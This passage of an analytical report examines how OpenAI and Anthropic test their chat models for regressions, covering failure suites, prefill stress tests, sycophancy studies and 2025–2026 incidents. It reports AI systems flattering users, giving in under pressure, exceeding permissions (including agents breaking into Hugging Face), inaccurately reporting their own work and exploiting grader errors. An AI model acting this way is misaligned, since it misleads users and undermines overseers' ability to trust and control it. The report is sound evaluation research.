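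On nonviolent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed every conversation in the suite. The conversion extended the line far below the earlier results and forecast a rate of 0.7, when the real rate was 11.4. On extremism, every result available for the conversion was zero, and it forecast a rate of 0.1 when the real rate was 4.6.

To score the forecasts, Williams and colleagues asked how surprising the real outcome would be if each forecast were true. If graders flag K of N real replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is

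−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

with lower scores being better. The simulation scored better in 6 of the 9 categories, and its average was lower too. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. Among the 512 possible ways to assign the nine differences, 24 favour the simulation at least as strongly as the actual result does, which gives a p-value of 24/512, or 0.047.

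About 97% of the simulation's net advantage comes from nonviolent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism. These are the categories where the conversion from suite scores to rates extrapolated too far, had a negative slope or had no failures to fit. The result is at least as much evidence against this conversion as against the suite, and a team could reasonably use the suite's scores without converting them to rates.

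### Corrections after the outcomes were known

The p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues write that readers should not treat the result as confirmatory. They had registered their statistical tests along with the forecasts, but after looking at the outcomes they found two errors in the registered figures for the competing forecasts.

One error made the suite-based forecasts worse than they should have been. The other was a transcription mistake in GPT-5.2's real rate for fabricated facts, entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. That figure mattered for a second comparison, in which the simulation competed with a forecast that nothing would change. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation:

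| Forecasts | p-value against the suite | p-value against no change |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.135 | 0.642 |
| April, outcomes unseen | 0.006 | 0.199 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.047 | 0.657 |

Correcting the errors was right, and both corrections weakened the case for OpenAI's own method. Even so, the final figures no longer have the protection of an analysis fixed in advance.

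### The forecast of no change

The no-change forecast uses the old model's production rate as the prediction for the new model. The simulation scored better than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but slightly worse on average.

This result depends largely on a few common kinds of misbehaviour, because the scoring rule gives them more weight. The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools almost exactly, while the no-change forecast of 65.0 per 100,000 was less than a third of the real rate. The simulation lost slightly more than this gain on fabricated facts, where the no-change forecast of 267.7 per 100,000 was much closer to the real rate. It fell further behind by greatly underestimating calculator hacking.

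The simulation was closer to the real rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most where little has changed. For example, the real harassment rate rose only from 56.0 to 63.4, but the simulation predicted 36.5.

The 8 out of 11 result partly reflects how the categories were chosen. Each had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so the no-change forecast was bound to be wrong by at least that much in every one. A team deciding whether to release a model does not know in advance which categories these will be. However, a no-change forecast can never warn of a regression, so it is useful only as a minimum standard for accuracy.

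A team can combine the two forecasts by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the simulation's forecast of 36.5. For hate, it gives about 31 instead of 25.1, against a real rate of 39.0. The adjustment can also make a forecast less accurate. For nonviolent wrongdoing, it gives 8.0, while the unadjusted forecast of 12.0 was close to the real rate of 11.4.

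### What a failure suite is for

OpenAI built Challenging Prompts to stress known weaknesses rather than to forecast rates. Calling its result on violent wrongdoing a false alarm assumes that the production rate is what matters. That rate gives every flagged reply equal weight, so a fall in minor violations can hide a rise in serious ones. If GPT-5.1 had become more willing to help a persistent user plan an assault, the suite could have correctly shown a decline even as the overall rate improved.

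OpenAI was still using Challenging Prompts for launch decisions in June 2026, and it argues that targeted tests are better suited to severe but rare harms. That is a good reason to run the suite, but not to treat a small change in the score as a forecast of what users will see. It is easy to make that mistake because OpenAI's cards list each new model's scores beside those of its predecessors.

The two methods disagreed again in July 2026. OpenAI's simulation predicted more disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, but the suite's score in that category improved slightly, from 0.944 to 0.948. Both results could be correct, because Sol may handle the suite's difficult conversations as well as GPT-5.5 did and still fail more often on ordinary ones. A team that gets conflicting results like these should read the flagged replies from both tests before deciding which result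 to act on.

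## Anthropic's tests of recovery from conversations that went wrong

After an update, a new model sometimes has to continue a conversation that an older model handled badly. If the woman with the houseplants returns to her conversation, for example, the assistant has already called her plan brilliant, and the new model can either go along with that verdict or correct it. In December 2025, Anthropic published results from what it calls stress-testing, which tests whether a model can correct course in such conversations.

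Anthropic takes real conversations that people shared through the Feedback button on Claude.ai, cuts them off partway through, and has a newer model write the next reply. The older model's replies stay in the transcript, labeled as the assistant's. Because a language model has no memory of the conversation apart from the transcript, the new model reads those replies as its own. Anthropic calls this technique prefilling. It says that Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, which makes it harder to change direction.

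### Recovery and recurrence

The prefill stress test measures how often a model corrects itself once a conversation has gone wrong. Anthropic notes that it does not measure how likely Claude is to respond well from the start. Suppose model A goes wrong in 100 of 10,000 conversations and corrects itself in 10 of those, while model B goes wrong in 500 and corrects itself in 185. B has a higher recovery rate than A, 37% compared with 10%, but it leaves 315 people with bad advice, compared with 90 for A. To test whether an old failure will recur, the conversation has to be cut off before the bad reply so that the new model writes its own.

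The errors in a prefilled history also come from a different model. When a model makes its own mistake, whatever caused it probably still affects the next reply. A high score on an older model's errors may therefore overstate how well the new model recovers from its own. A team could check this by running the new model with a simulated user until it fails, then continuing from that point.

Conversations can also start well and get worse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a few simulated conversations about influence operations in which the model correctly refused, then gave in under pressure, often calling its earlier caution excessive. Testing for this weakness requires a history in which the model gave a sound reply and the user then objected, because a history that is already bad cannot reveal it.

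### Suicide and self-harm

Anthropic's first set consisted of conversations in which users had expressed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other mental health struggles. It ran the models without the system prompt that Claude.ai uses, so the results describe the models and not the finished product. Anthropic also tested the models on single messages that clearly indicated risk and in longer simulated conversations. These are the shares of appropriate responses:

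| Model | Single messages | Simulated conversations | Prefill stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1, the oldest of the three, handled single messages almost as well as its successors but failed to recover in nearly two-thirds of the stress-test conversations. A developer who tested only single messages would have seen a difference of about 1.5 percentage points between models that differ by up to 55 points in recovery.

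The stress test may favour the newer models because its conversations come from older ones, as with OpenAI's mental health category in October 2025. Anthropic generates the simulated conversations from written scenarios, so they have less of this problem. The three models rank in the same order on them, with a 30-point gap between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, so much of the improvement is probably real.

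Anthropic originally reported 70% for Opus 4.5, slightly below Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that this figure came from an earlier version of Opus 4.5 and that Anthropic had since corrected the post. The two versions' scores differed by 21 points, more than the corrected gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had the highest score yet on the suicide and self-harm test, but the difference from Opus 4.5 was within the margin of error. Opus 4.5 had already scored 91%, so its successor could improve by at most nine points.

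### Faults that the grader did not look for

The next model, Sonnet 4.6, recovered more often than Sonnet 4.5 and scored about as well as Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's subject experts read the test transcripts and found new faults that the automated grader had no criteria for. In long conversations with people in crisis, Sonnet 4.6 sometimes mentioned crisis services late or never, or offered itself as an alternative to a helpline. It also asked for details about self-harm injuries without a clinical reason, and agreed with users who were afraid to seek help from crisis services. Anthropic changed the Claude.ai system prompt and reports that this appeared to reduce the faults to about the level of Sonnet 4.5. Companies that build on the model directly do not get that prompt unless they add it themselves.

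A team usually writes its grading criteria after reading old failures, so the criteria describe what earlier models did wrong. A new model can meet all of them and still fail in a new way. To catch such failures, somebody has to read a sample of the replies that passed, because the grader would pass the same replies however often the team reran the suite.

Anthropic then revised the grader for its simulated suicide and self-harm conversations to cover these faults, splitting it into one grader for suicide and one for self-harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners can use, gives new scores for older models. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced both the grader and the model that plays the user. The new simulated user is more persuasive, and the new grader is slightly stricter. The same models' scores changed a great deal:

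| Model | Original grader | Revised graders | New grader and simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 82% | 64% | not reported |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 76% | 70% |
| Mythos Preview | not reported | 94% | 54% |

All of these scores are even percentages, and the published margins of error fit a set of 50 conversations. Even with so few conversations, a fall from 94% to 54% is far too large to be due to chance. Mythos Preview scored 18 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 under the revised graders and 16 points lower after the later changes, though the second gap could be due to chance.

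The suicide and self-harm sections of those two cards don't report prefill stress-test scores or how many of the replies in Opus 4.5's 91% would count as appropriate under the stricter criteria. Anthropic could find out the latter by regrading the old replies, if it saved them.

Expert readers also found that two faults Anthropic had reported in Opus 4.6 returned in Opus 4.8. Compared with Opus 4.7, it more often suggested clinically disputed substitutes for self-harm and made inaccurate promises about the confidentiality of crisis lines. Yet Opus 4.8 scored 58% in the simulated conversations, against 44% for Opus 4.7, a difference within the margin of error. Because an overall score can rise while known faults return, a failure suite should have a separate yes-or-no item for each fault the developer has already tried to fix.

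### Why Opus 4.5 rarely corrected flattery

Anthropic also used prefilling to test for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of the prefilled conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, in 37%.

Opus 4.5 did much better in Anthropic's automated audit, in which one Claude model plays a user over dozens of exchanges with the model under test and another model grades the transcript. Humans check some of the grades. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions, where lower is better. These figures are relative, so they don't show how often any of the models flattered the simulated user.

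Anthropic attributes the stress-test results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and found in testing that users can experience this as excessive. It reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks that likely explains the model's lower score. Anthropic knows how it trained these models, so its explanation deserves some weight. But the models also differ in size and in many other ways, and Anthropic does not report a comparison of models that differ only in their pushback training.

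The different starting points could account for much of the contrast without any trade-off. In the audit, Opus 4.5 wrote every assistant reply itself, so if it began frankly, it had its own frank replies to stay consistent with. In the stress test, it continued from whatever the older model had written. Opus 4.5 could be good at avoiding flattery but poor at retracting it. It recovered in 91% of the suicide and self-harm conversations, so it can't be generally unable to change direction. It may break with earlier replies when a user is in danger but let mild over-praise stand.

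The 10% is hard to interpret because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations for this test without filtering them for bad replies, so some may have contained nothing to correct. If the score is a share of all the conversations and only a fifth of them were sycophantic, a model that corrected all of those and left the others alone would score 20%. Haiku 4.5's 37% would then include unnecessary corrections, which would fit Anthropic's remark that its pushback can feel excessive. If nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, 37% would be the best of three poor results.

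The grader may also have required an explicit retraction. If the older model called a business plan brilliant and the new model lists the plan's weaknesses without mentioning the earlier praise, graders could disagree about whether that counts as a correction. It is unclear which version of Opus 4.5 scored 10%, because Anthropic's later correction mentions only the suicide and self-harm result.

Anthropic did not give an Opus 4.1 score for the sycophancy stress test. The three newer models rarely changed course, but without that score readers cannot tell whether any of them was worse than its predecessor.

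### The 2026 study of personal guidance

Anthropic published another sycophancy stress test four months later, this time on conversations it had selected for sycophantic replies. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a random sample of a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April. Keeping only one conversation per user left about 639,000. A classifier labeled about 38,000 of them as requests for personal guidance, such as advice on whether to take a job or what to do about a partner.

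The automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of all the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to concentrate on relationships, which made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

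The 9% figure is also a reason for caution about the earlier stress test. If the unfiltered conversations in that test were sycophantic at a similar rate, Opus 4.5's 10% was close to the highest score a model could legitimately get. Anthropic did not publish the true share, which was probably higher because the conversations came from older models and from users who chose to send feedback.

Anthropic next looked for what made Claude give in. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The difference in pushback explains little of the problem. If pushback adds nine points to the rate of sycophancy, then pushback being six points more common adds only about half a point overall, but relationship conversations were 16 points above the average. Most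 of the excess must have another cause, unless pushback is far more effective when the subject is a relationship. Anthropic mentions one plausible cause, that Claude hears only one side of the story.

Anthropic identified the forms of pushback that tended to produce sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving large amounts of one-sided detail. It used these patterns to write synthetic training conversations about relationships. Claude produced two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview received this training.

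For the stress test, Anthropic looked for personal guidance conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It searched conversations that users had shared through the Feedback button, which accepts both thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the search could find cases where the user was happy with the flattery. Anthropic then prefilled part of each conversation and graded the new reply.

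Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and according to Anthropic's announcement of the study, Mythos Preview halved the rate again. Both models also improved significantly across all guidance topics combined. These results measure remaining sycophancy, so lower is better, whereas the December scores measured successful corrections. The two tests also used different conversations, so their results can't be combined into one trend.

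In one conversation, a user asked whether some text messages came across as anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages themselves were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In another, a user wanted praise for their writing and eventually asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on it. Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while Mythos Preview said it had too little information to judge.

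### What caused the improvement

Anthropic warns that it cannot say how much the new training data contributed, because many things change between models and it had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the synthetic conversations for comparison. In its summary, Anthropic is less careful and says that the improvement "generalized" from relationships to other topics, which assumes that the relationship training caused it. Some other change that made the whole model less sycophantic would explain an improvement on every topic just as well.

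The dates are another reason for doubt about Mythos Preview. The sampled conversations came from March and April 2026, but Anthropic was using an early version of the model internally on 24 February and published its system card on 7 April. Training scenarios based on that sample could have influenced only the last weeks of the model's development, unless Anthropic had already found the same patterns in older data.

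The missing comparison would require training the same model twice, once with the synthetic conversations and once without, and running both versions on the same prefixes. Repeating the whole training process would be expensive, but a developer could cut the cost by adding or omitting the conversations in a short final stage of training.

### When failures also become training data

Even with that comparison, a developer would need to know how widely the improvement applies. The failures a developer tests are also an obvious source of training material, but using them for both weakens the test. In the extreme case, the model trains on the stored conversations and learns what to say in each one. It then passes the suite, but nobody knows how it would handle a slightly different conversation.

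Anthropic trained on synthetic conversations, which avoids the crudest form of this problem. However, it took their patterns from conversations in which Claude had been sycophantic, and does not say in its main account whether the test included any of those same conversations. Even if it did not, the test would probably contain many of the forms of pushback that the model had practised resisting.

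Such a fix might miss cases like the houseplant conversation, where the assistant offers praise unprompted and the woman never argues with it. A model that has learned to hold its position under criticism could still flatter her, because it hasn't yet taken a position to defend.

Training can also go too far and teach a model to resist every objection. Such a model would do well on a test set in which every user who objects is wrong, so the suite also needs conversations in which the user's correction is right and the assistant should change its mind.

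Claude models also graded both the training replies and the final test, which used Sonnet 4.5. If the graders make the same mistakes, training can teach a model to exploit them without making it less sycophantic, and its test score will still improve. Anthropic checked a small number of grades by hand, using conversations that users had given permission to review. People could reduce this risk further by labelling a sample of the old and new models' replies without knowing which model wrote them.

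### Held-out cases and rewritten variants

The usual protection is to set aside some failures before training on the rest. If one incident produced twenty similar conversations, a random split would put near-copies on both sides, so the team should keep each incident's conversations together. It can also hold out a whole pattern, for example by training on conversations in which users criticise the assistant's first answer and testing on ones in which users supply one-sided detail. If the model improves on both, the training has probably taught it something broader than how to respond to one kind of objection. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it tested GPT-6 Astra partly on prompts from an attacker model that had supplied no training data.

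Anthropic's study includes a partial held-out test, because the synthetic conversations were all about relationships and the stress test also covered other topics. The improvement across topics is therefore the study's best evidence against a narrow fix. But the combined result includes relationship conversations. If they made up a third of the test and every topic started with the same rate of sycophancy, halving the rate on relationships alone would lower the combined rate by a sixth. The other topics are also held out only by subject, since users who ask about money or work can push back in the same ways as users who ask about a partner.

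A held-out set loses its value as developers study the model's failures on it and adjust the training to fix them. Those conversations then belong with the training material, and the team needs new ones. Conversations recorded after the training data was finalized are a natural replacement, since the model cannot have learned from them.

Rewritten variants test whether a fix depends on details that should not matter. One variant could replace the houseplant boxes with candles that sell for $45 and cost $41 to make and send. Another could lower the cost of each box from $26 to $8, so that 500 subscribers would leave $11,000 a month after that cost and some of the earlier praise would be deserved. A model that has learned to criticize subscription businesses would pass the first variant and fail the second. For a prefill test, the writer also has to change the old assistant's replies to match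 the new figures.

Testers should also run the old model on the variants, because the variants may be harder than the original conversations. Suppose the old model passes 40 of 100 originals and 38 of 100 variants, while the new model passes 90 originals and 65 variants. The variants are only slightly harder for the old model, but the new model's gain shrinks from 50 cases to 27. Nearly half of the improvement on the originals did not carry over to the variants.

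Anthropic has published some results for altered prompts, but it wrote them to make its tests harder, not to check for overlap with training. It reported that Opus 4.6 gave a harmless response 99.27% of the time on its standard set of harmful single-message requests and 99.19% of the time on a set intended to be harder. Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview did slightly better on the harder set than on the standard one, mainly because the harder set left out a category about illegal drugs. Anthropic retired the harder set with Opus 4.8, saying it had provided little information beyond the original prompts. The company now relies on experts to keep the standard set up to date.

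A model that had merely learned the original prompts should score worse on altered ones, so nearly equal scores are evidence against a narrow fix. That evidence is weak when models score 99% on both, because there is almost no room for a difference to appear. These prompts were also single messages with no bad history to recover from, so the results are little help in judging whether variants would be useful in a prefill stress test, where published scores range from 10% to more than 90%.

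## Regressions in GPT-4o and Claude that tests missed in 2025

Held-out cases and rewritten variants help only with failures a developer already knows about. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each released changes that made their assistants worse in ways their tests had not shown, and both learned of the problems largely from users. Outsiders have not seen these tests, so the companies' own accounts are the main evidence of what went wrong.

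### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

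By Sunday, OpenAI knew from feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had done well in OpenAI's tests before release. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the ones that tested behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

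The OpenAI safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company had some tests for deception and invented facts, but used them mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy.

Some expert testers who tried the updated GPT-4o by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against the update's good scores. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

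OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. It also had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of the release process. So before April, it could probably have built a small test suite from earlier versions' flattering replies.

Such a suite might still have underestimated the regression. If the old version already flattered the user in most of the stored conversations, the new version could not do much worse on them. The change would have been easier to see in conversations where the old version had disagreed with an angry or impulsive user and the new version agreed.

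The A/B test could not fill the gap because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had also introduced the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. If training had taught the model to please people at the expense of honesty, this would have appeared as an improvement in a test that measured how pleased they were.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes combined to cause the problem. The update included new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Together, they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A developer therefore has to run its failure suite on the finished candidate, even if every component has passed.

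In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to expand its evaluations. In May it also committed to treating deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let some users volunteer to test updates before release.

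### The sycophancy test for GPT-5

Just over three months after the rollback, OpenAI published a sycophancy test in the GPT-5 system card. The test used a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad reply. OpenAI describes the source conversations as representative of production data but does not say whether they included any of the April complaints. The score reflects how sycophantic the replies are, so a score of 0.145 does not necessarily mean that 14.5% of them were sycophantic.

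| Model | Score (lower is better) | Change from GPT-4o | Change in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | | |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −64% | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | −72% | not reported |

The live figures come from early A/B tests, in which OpenAI measured how common sycophancy was in a random sample of replies. OpenAI had also tested the April update with real users, but this time it measured sycophancy itself as well as people's reactions to the model.

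A live trial can also detect sycophancy that builds over several turns, which a test of single replies may miss. OpenAI called the live figures preliminary, but they fell by about as much as the offline score.

That agreement is encouraging, though it covers only one pair of models. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score of this kind as a reward when training GPT-5, so any sycophancy that the graders all missed could have inflated both results.

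Two outside studies, summarised in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Both studies concern later models, so they support the general trend but not the figures for GPT-5.

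The card has no score for the version that OpenAI withdrew in April. The GPT-4o in the table was the most recent version at the time. To confirm that the sycophancy test detects the original fault, OpenAI would have to run the test on both the April update and the version before it. If the two scores were close, the test could have missed the regression that prompted it.

### Claude in August and September 2025

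The GPT-4o problem came from a newly trained model, while the Claude problem came from the systems that run the models. Claude users could get worse replies even though their chosen model had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate bugs.

From 5 August, Anthropic's systems mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming feature that would let the model read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

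A second bug began on 25 August. A faulty configuration on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that did not belong. The answer to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle of it, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the configuration change on 2 September.

The remaining bug was in the step that chooses the next word from a list of likely candidates. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely words, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 hid the fault until late August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because the company believed it had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

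Complaints began in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. According to its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025), it had identified the causes and put mitigations in place by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

### Why the evaluations looked normal

Before fully releasing a change, Anthropic usually ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks. Its engineers also tried the system by hand and released changes to a small group first. Anthropic says the evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

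Suppose Claude writes a program with a stray character that causes an error, then runs the program, sees the error and corrects it. A benchmark that checks only the finished program records a pass, even though the user waited longer and watched Claude make a silly mistake. To detect such mistakes, the developer has to grade the intermediate steps or count the corrections.

Users could also get several bad replies in a row, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A failure suite that tests only one reply to each stored prefix would not reproduce a run of bad replies.

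The suite would also have caught few of the misrouted requests. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, only one or two of 200 test cases sent through the live system would have been misrouted. Even in the worst hour, the overall score would have fallen by only about 5 points if misrouted requests failed 30 percentage points more often than others. A suite of about 200 cases with one reply each can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more, as calculated earlier.

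The word-selection bug was especially hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, which an engineer might reasonably blame on the model's ordinary randomness.

Anthropic's privacy rules made the bugs harder to find. The rules restrict when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept engineers from examining many of the bad replies that could have helped them reproduce the bugs. The symptoms varied between platforms, so the conversations users reported did not point to a single cause.

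Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. This simple rule can run on almost any reply, though it needs exceptions for people who ask for Thai. The company also developed evaluations that can better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems, and promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

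### Three reasons for a miss

These incidents show three ways a suite of stored tests can miss a regression. The suite may have no case for the behaviour, as with sycophancy in April. Its relevant cases may be too insensitive, as when a benchmark passes a program even though Claude had to repair it. Or the fault may be in a part of the serving system that the tests never use, such as the routing of live requests.

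Each reason for missing a failure calls for a different remedy. Testing more conversations about business plans might reveal flattery but not a routing error, which the team might find by running coding tasks on the live servers. When users report a failure that the suite missed, the team can use those users' conversations to find out why the suite missed it.

The team runs a reported conversation several times on the old and new versions in its usual test environment. If the new version clearly does worse, the suite probably lacked a similar case, and the team can add this one. If the suite already had a similar case, the team should check whether the grader is too lenient or the suite needs more replies per case.

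If both versions do well in the test environment, the team sends the same prefix through the live product many times, with the same model, system prompt and settings. A higher failure rate there suggests that the serving system is causing the extra failures.

To detect a serving fault, the team can also compare the probabilities that two servers give to the same next word. These should be nearly equal if both servers are working correctly. This can reveal a fault even when the model recovers from its mistakes and gives a good final answer.

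The team also has to run the suite at the right time. Zhou lists changes to the model, prompts and documents as occasions to rerun a suite. A team that followed this list strictly would have had no reason to run tests on 29 August, when Anthropic changed only how it distributed requests. A team that tests continuously doesn't have to guess which changes matter.

### Similar cases in 2026

Claude Code users complained again in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic's tests again did not at first reproduce the problems they described. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, all changes to the product around the model.

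On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It wanted to shorten waits that could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but Anthropic accepted the loss in return for speed. Users disagreed with that tradeoff, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

A change on 26 March was meant to save money by deleting Claude's older reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude gradually lost access to the reasons for its actions. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. An ordinary replay of a stored prefix would have missed it too, because no session would sit idle for an hour.

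The third change was a system prompt instruction that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and set a tighter limit on text between actions. Anthropic released it on 16 April after several weeks of testing showed no regressions. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

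The drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will also release changes more gradually when they might reduce intelligence, and have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives a comparable account of a model that works on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It says improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, but gives no figures. Because OpenAI also added monitoring and changed the model's training, readers cannot tell how much the tests contributed.

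OpenAI also replayed a small number of the situations with its new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It cautions that the model might not repeat the same action in a replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. As with other suites built from earlier failures, the choice of situation may favour the newer model. The announcement also omits the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate how high Astra's true rate could be.

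### Releases that tests stopped

No published account appears to show that a failure suite, as distinct from other tests, stopped a release. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the model after internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. Its accounts to users of what it had done were not always accurate, and it sometimes went beyond its assigned task without permission.

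Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, notes that the new model reportedly improved on laziness but got worse at honesty and at seeking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and for telling users about its work.

OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode to let regressions in behaviour block a launch, and it did so here. By September 2026, it also required models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them. Some of the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed may have come from earlier incidents, because the Hugging Face evaluation measures a similar fault, but neither Rai nor Pearl reports where the tests came from.

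The tests on the Claude Code prompt led Anthropic to undo a change, but only after users had spent four days with it. Successful tests may also be underreported, because a company has to explain a failure that its users have seen but has little reason to report one that it fixed before release. The lack of documented cases in which failure suites prevented a bad release is therefore only weak evidence that they rarely do so.

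A company can also release a model after its tests detect a regression, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-main. It did so again on 29 October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, although it made fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

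The new version's replies to health questions were about 12% shorter. The length-adjusted score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and the score on the harder questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8. On a separate mental health test, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97 points, so if the old one was similarly precise, chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

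OpenAI released the update anyway. It published the drops in accuracy and health scores but no comparative results for flattery, so readers cannot judge how much the model improved in that respect.

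## Application developers facing a model they do not control

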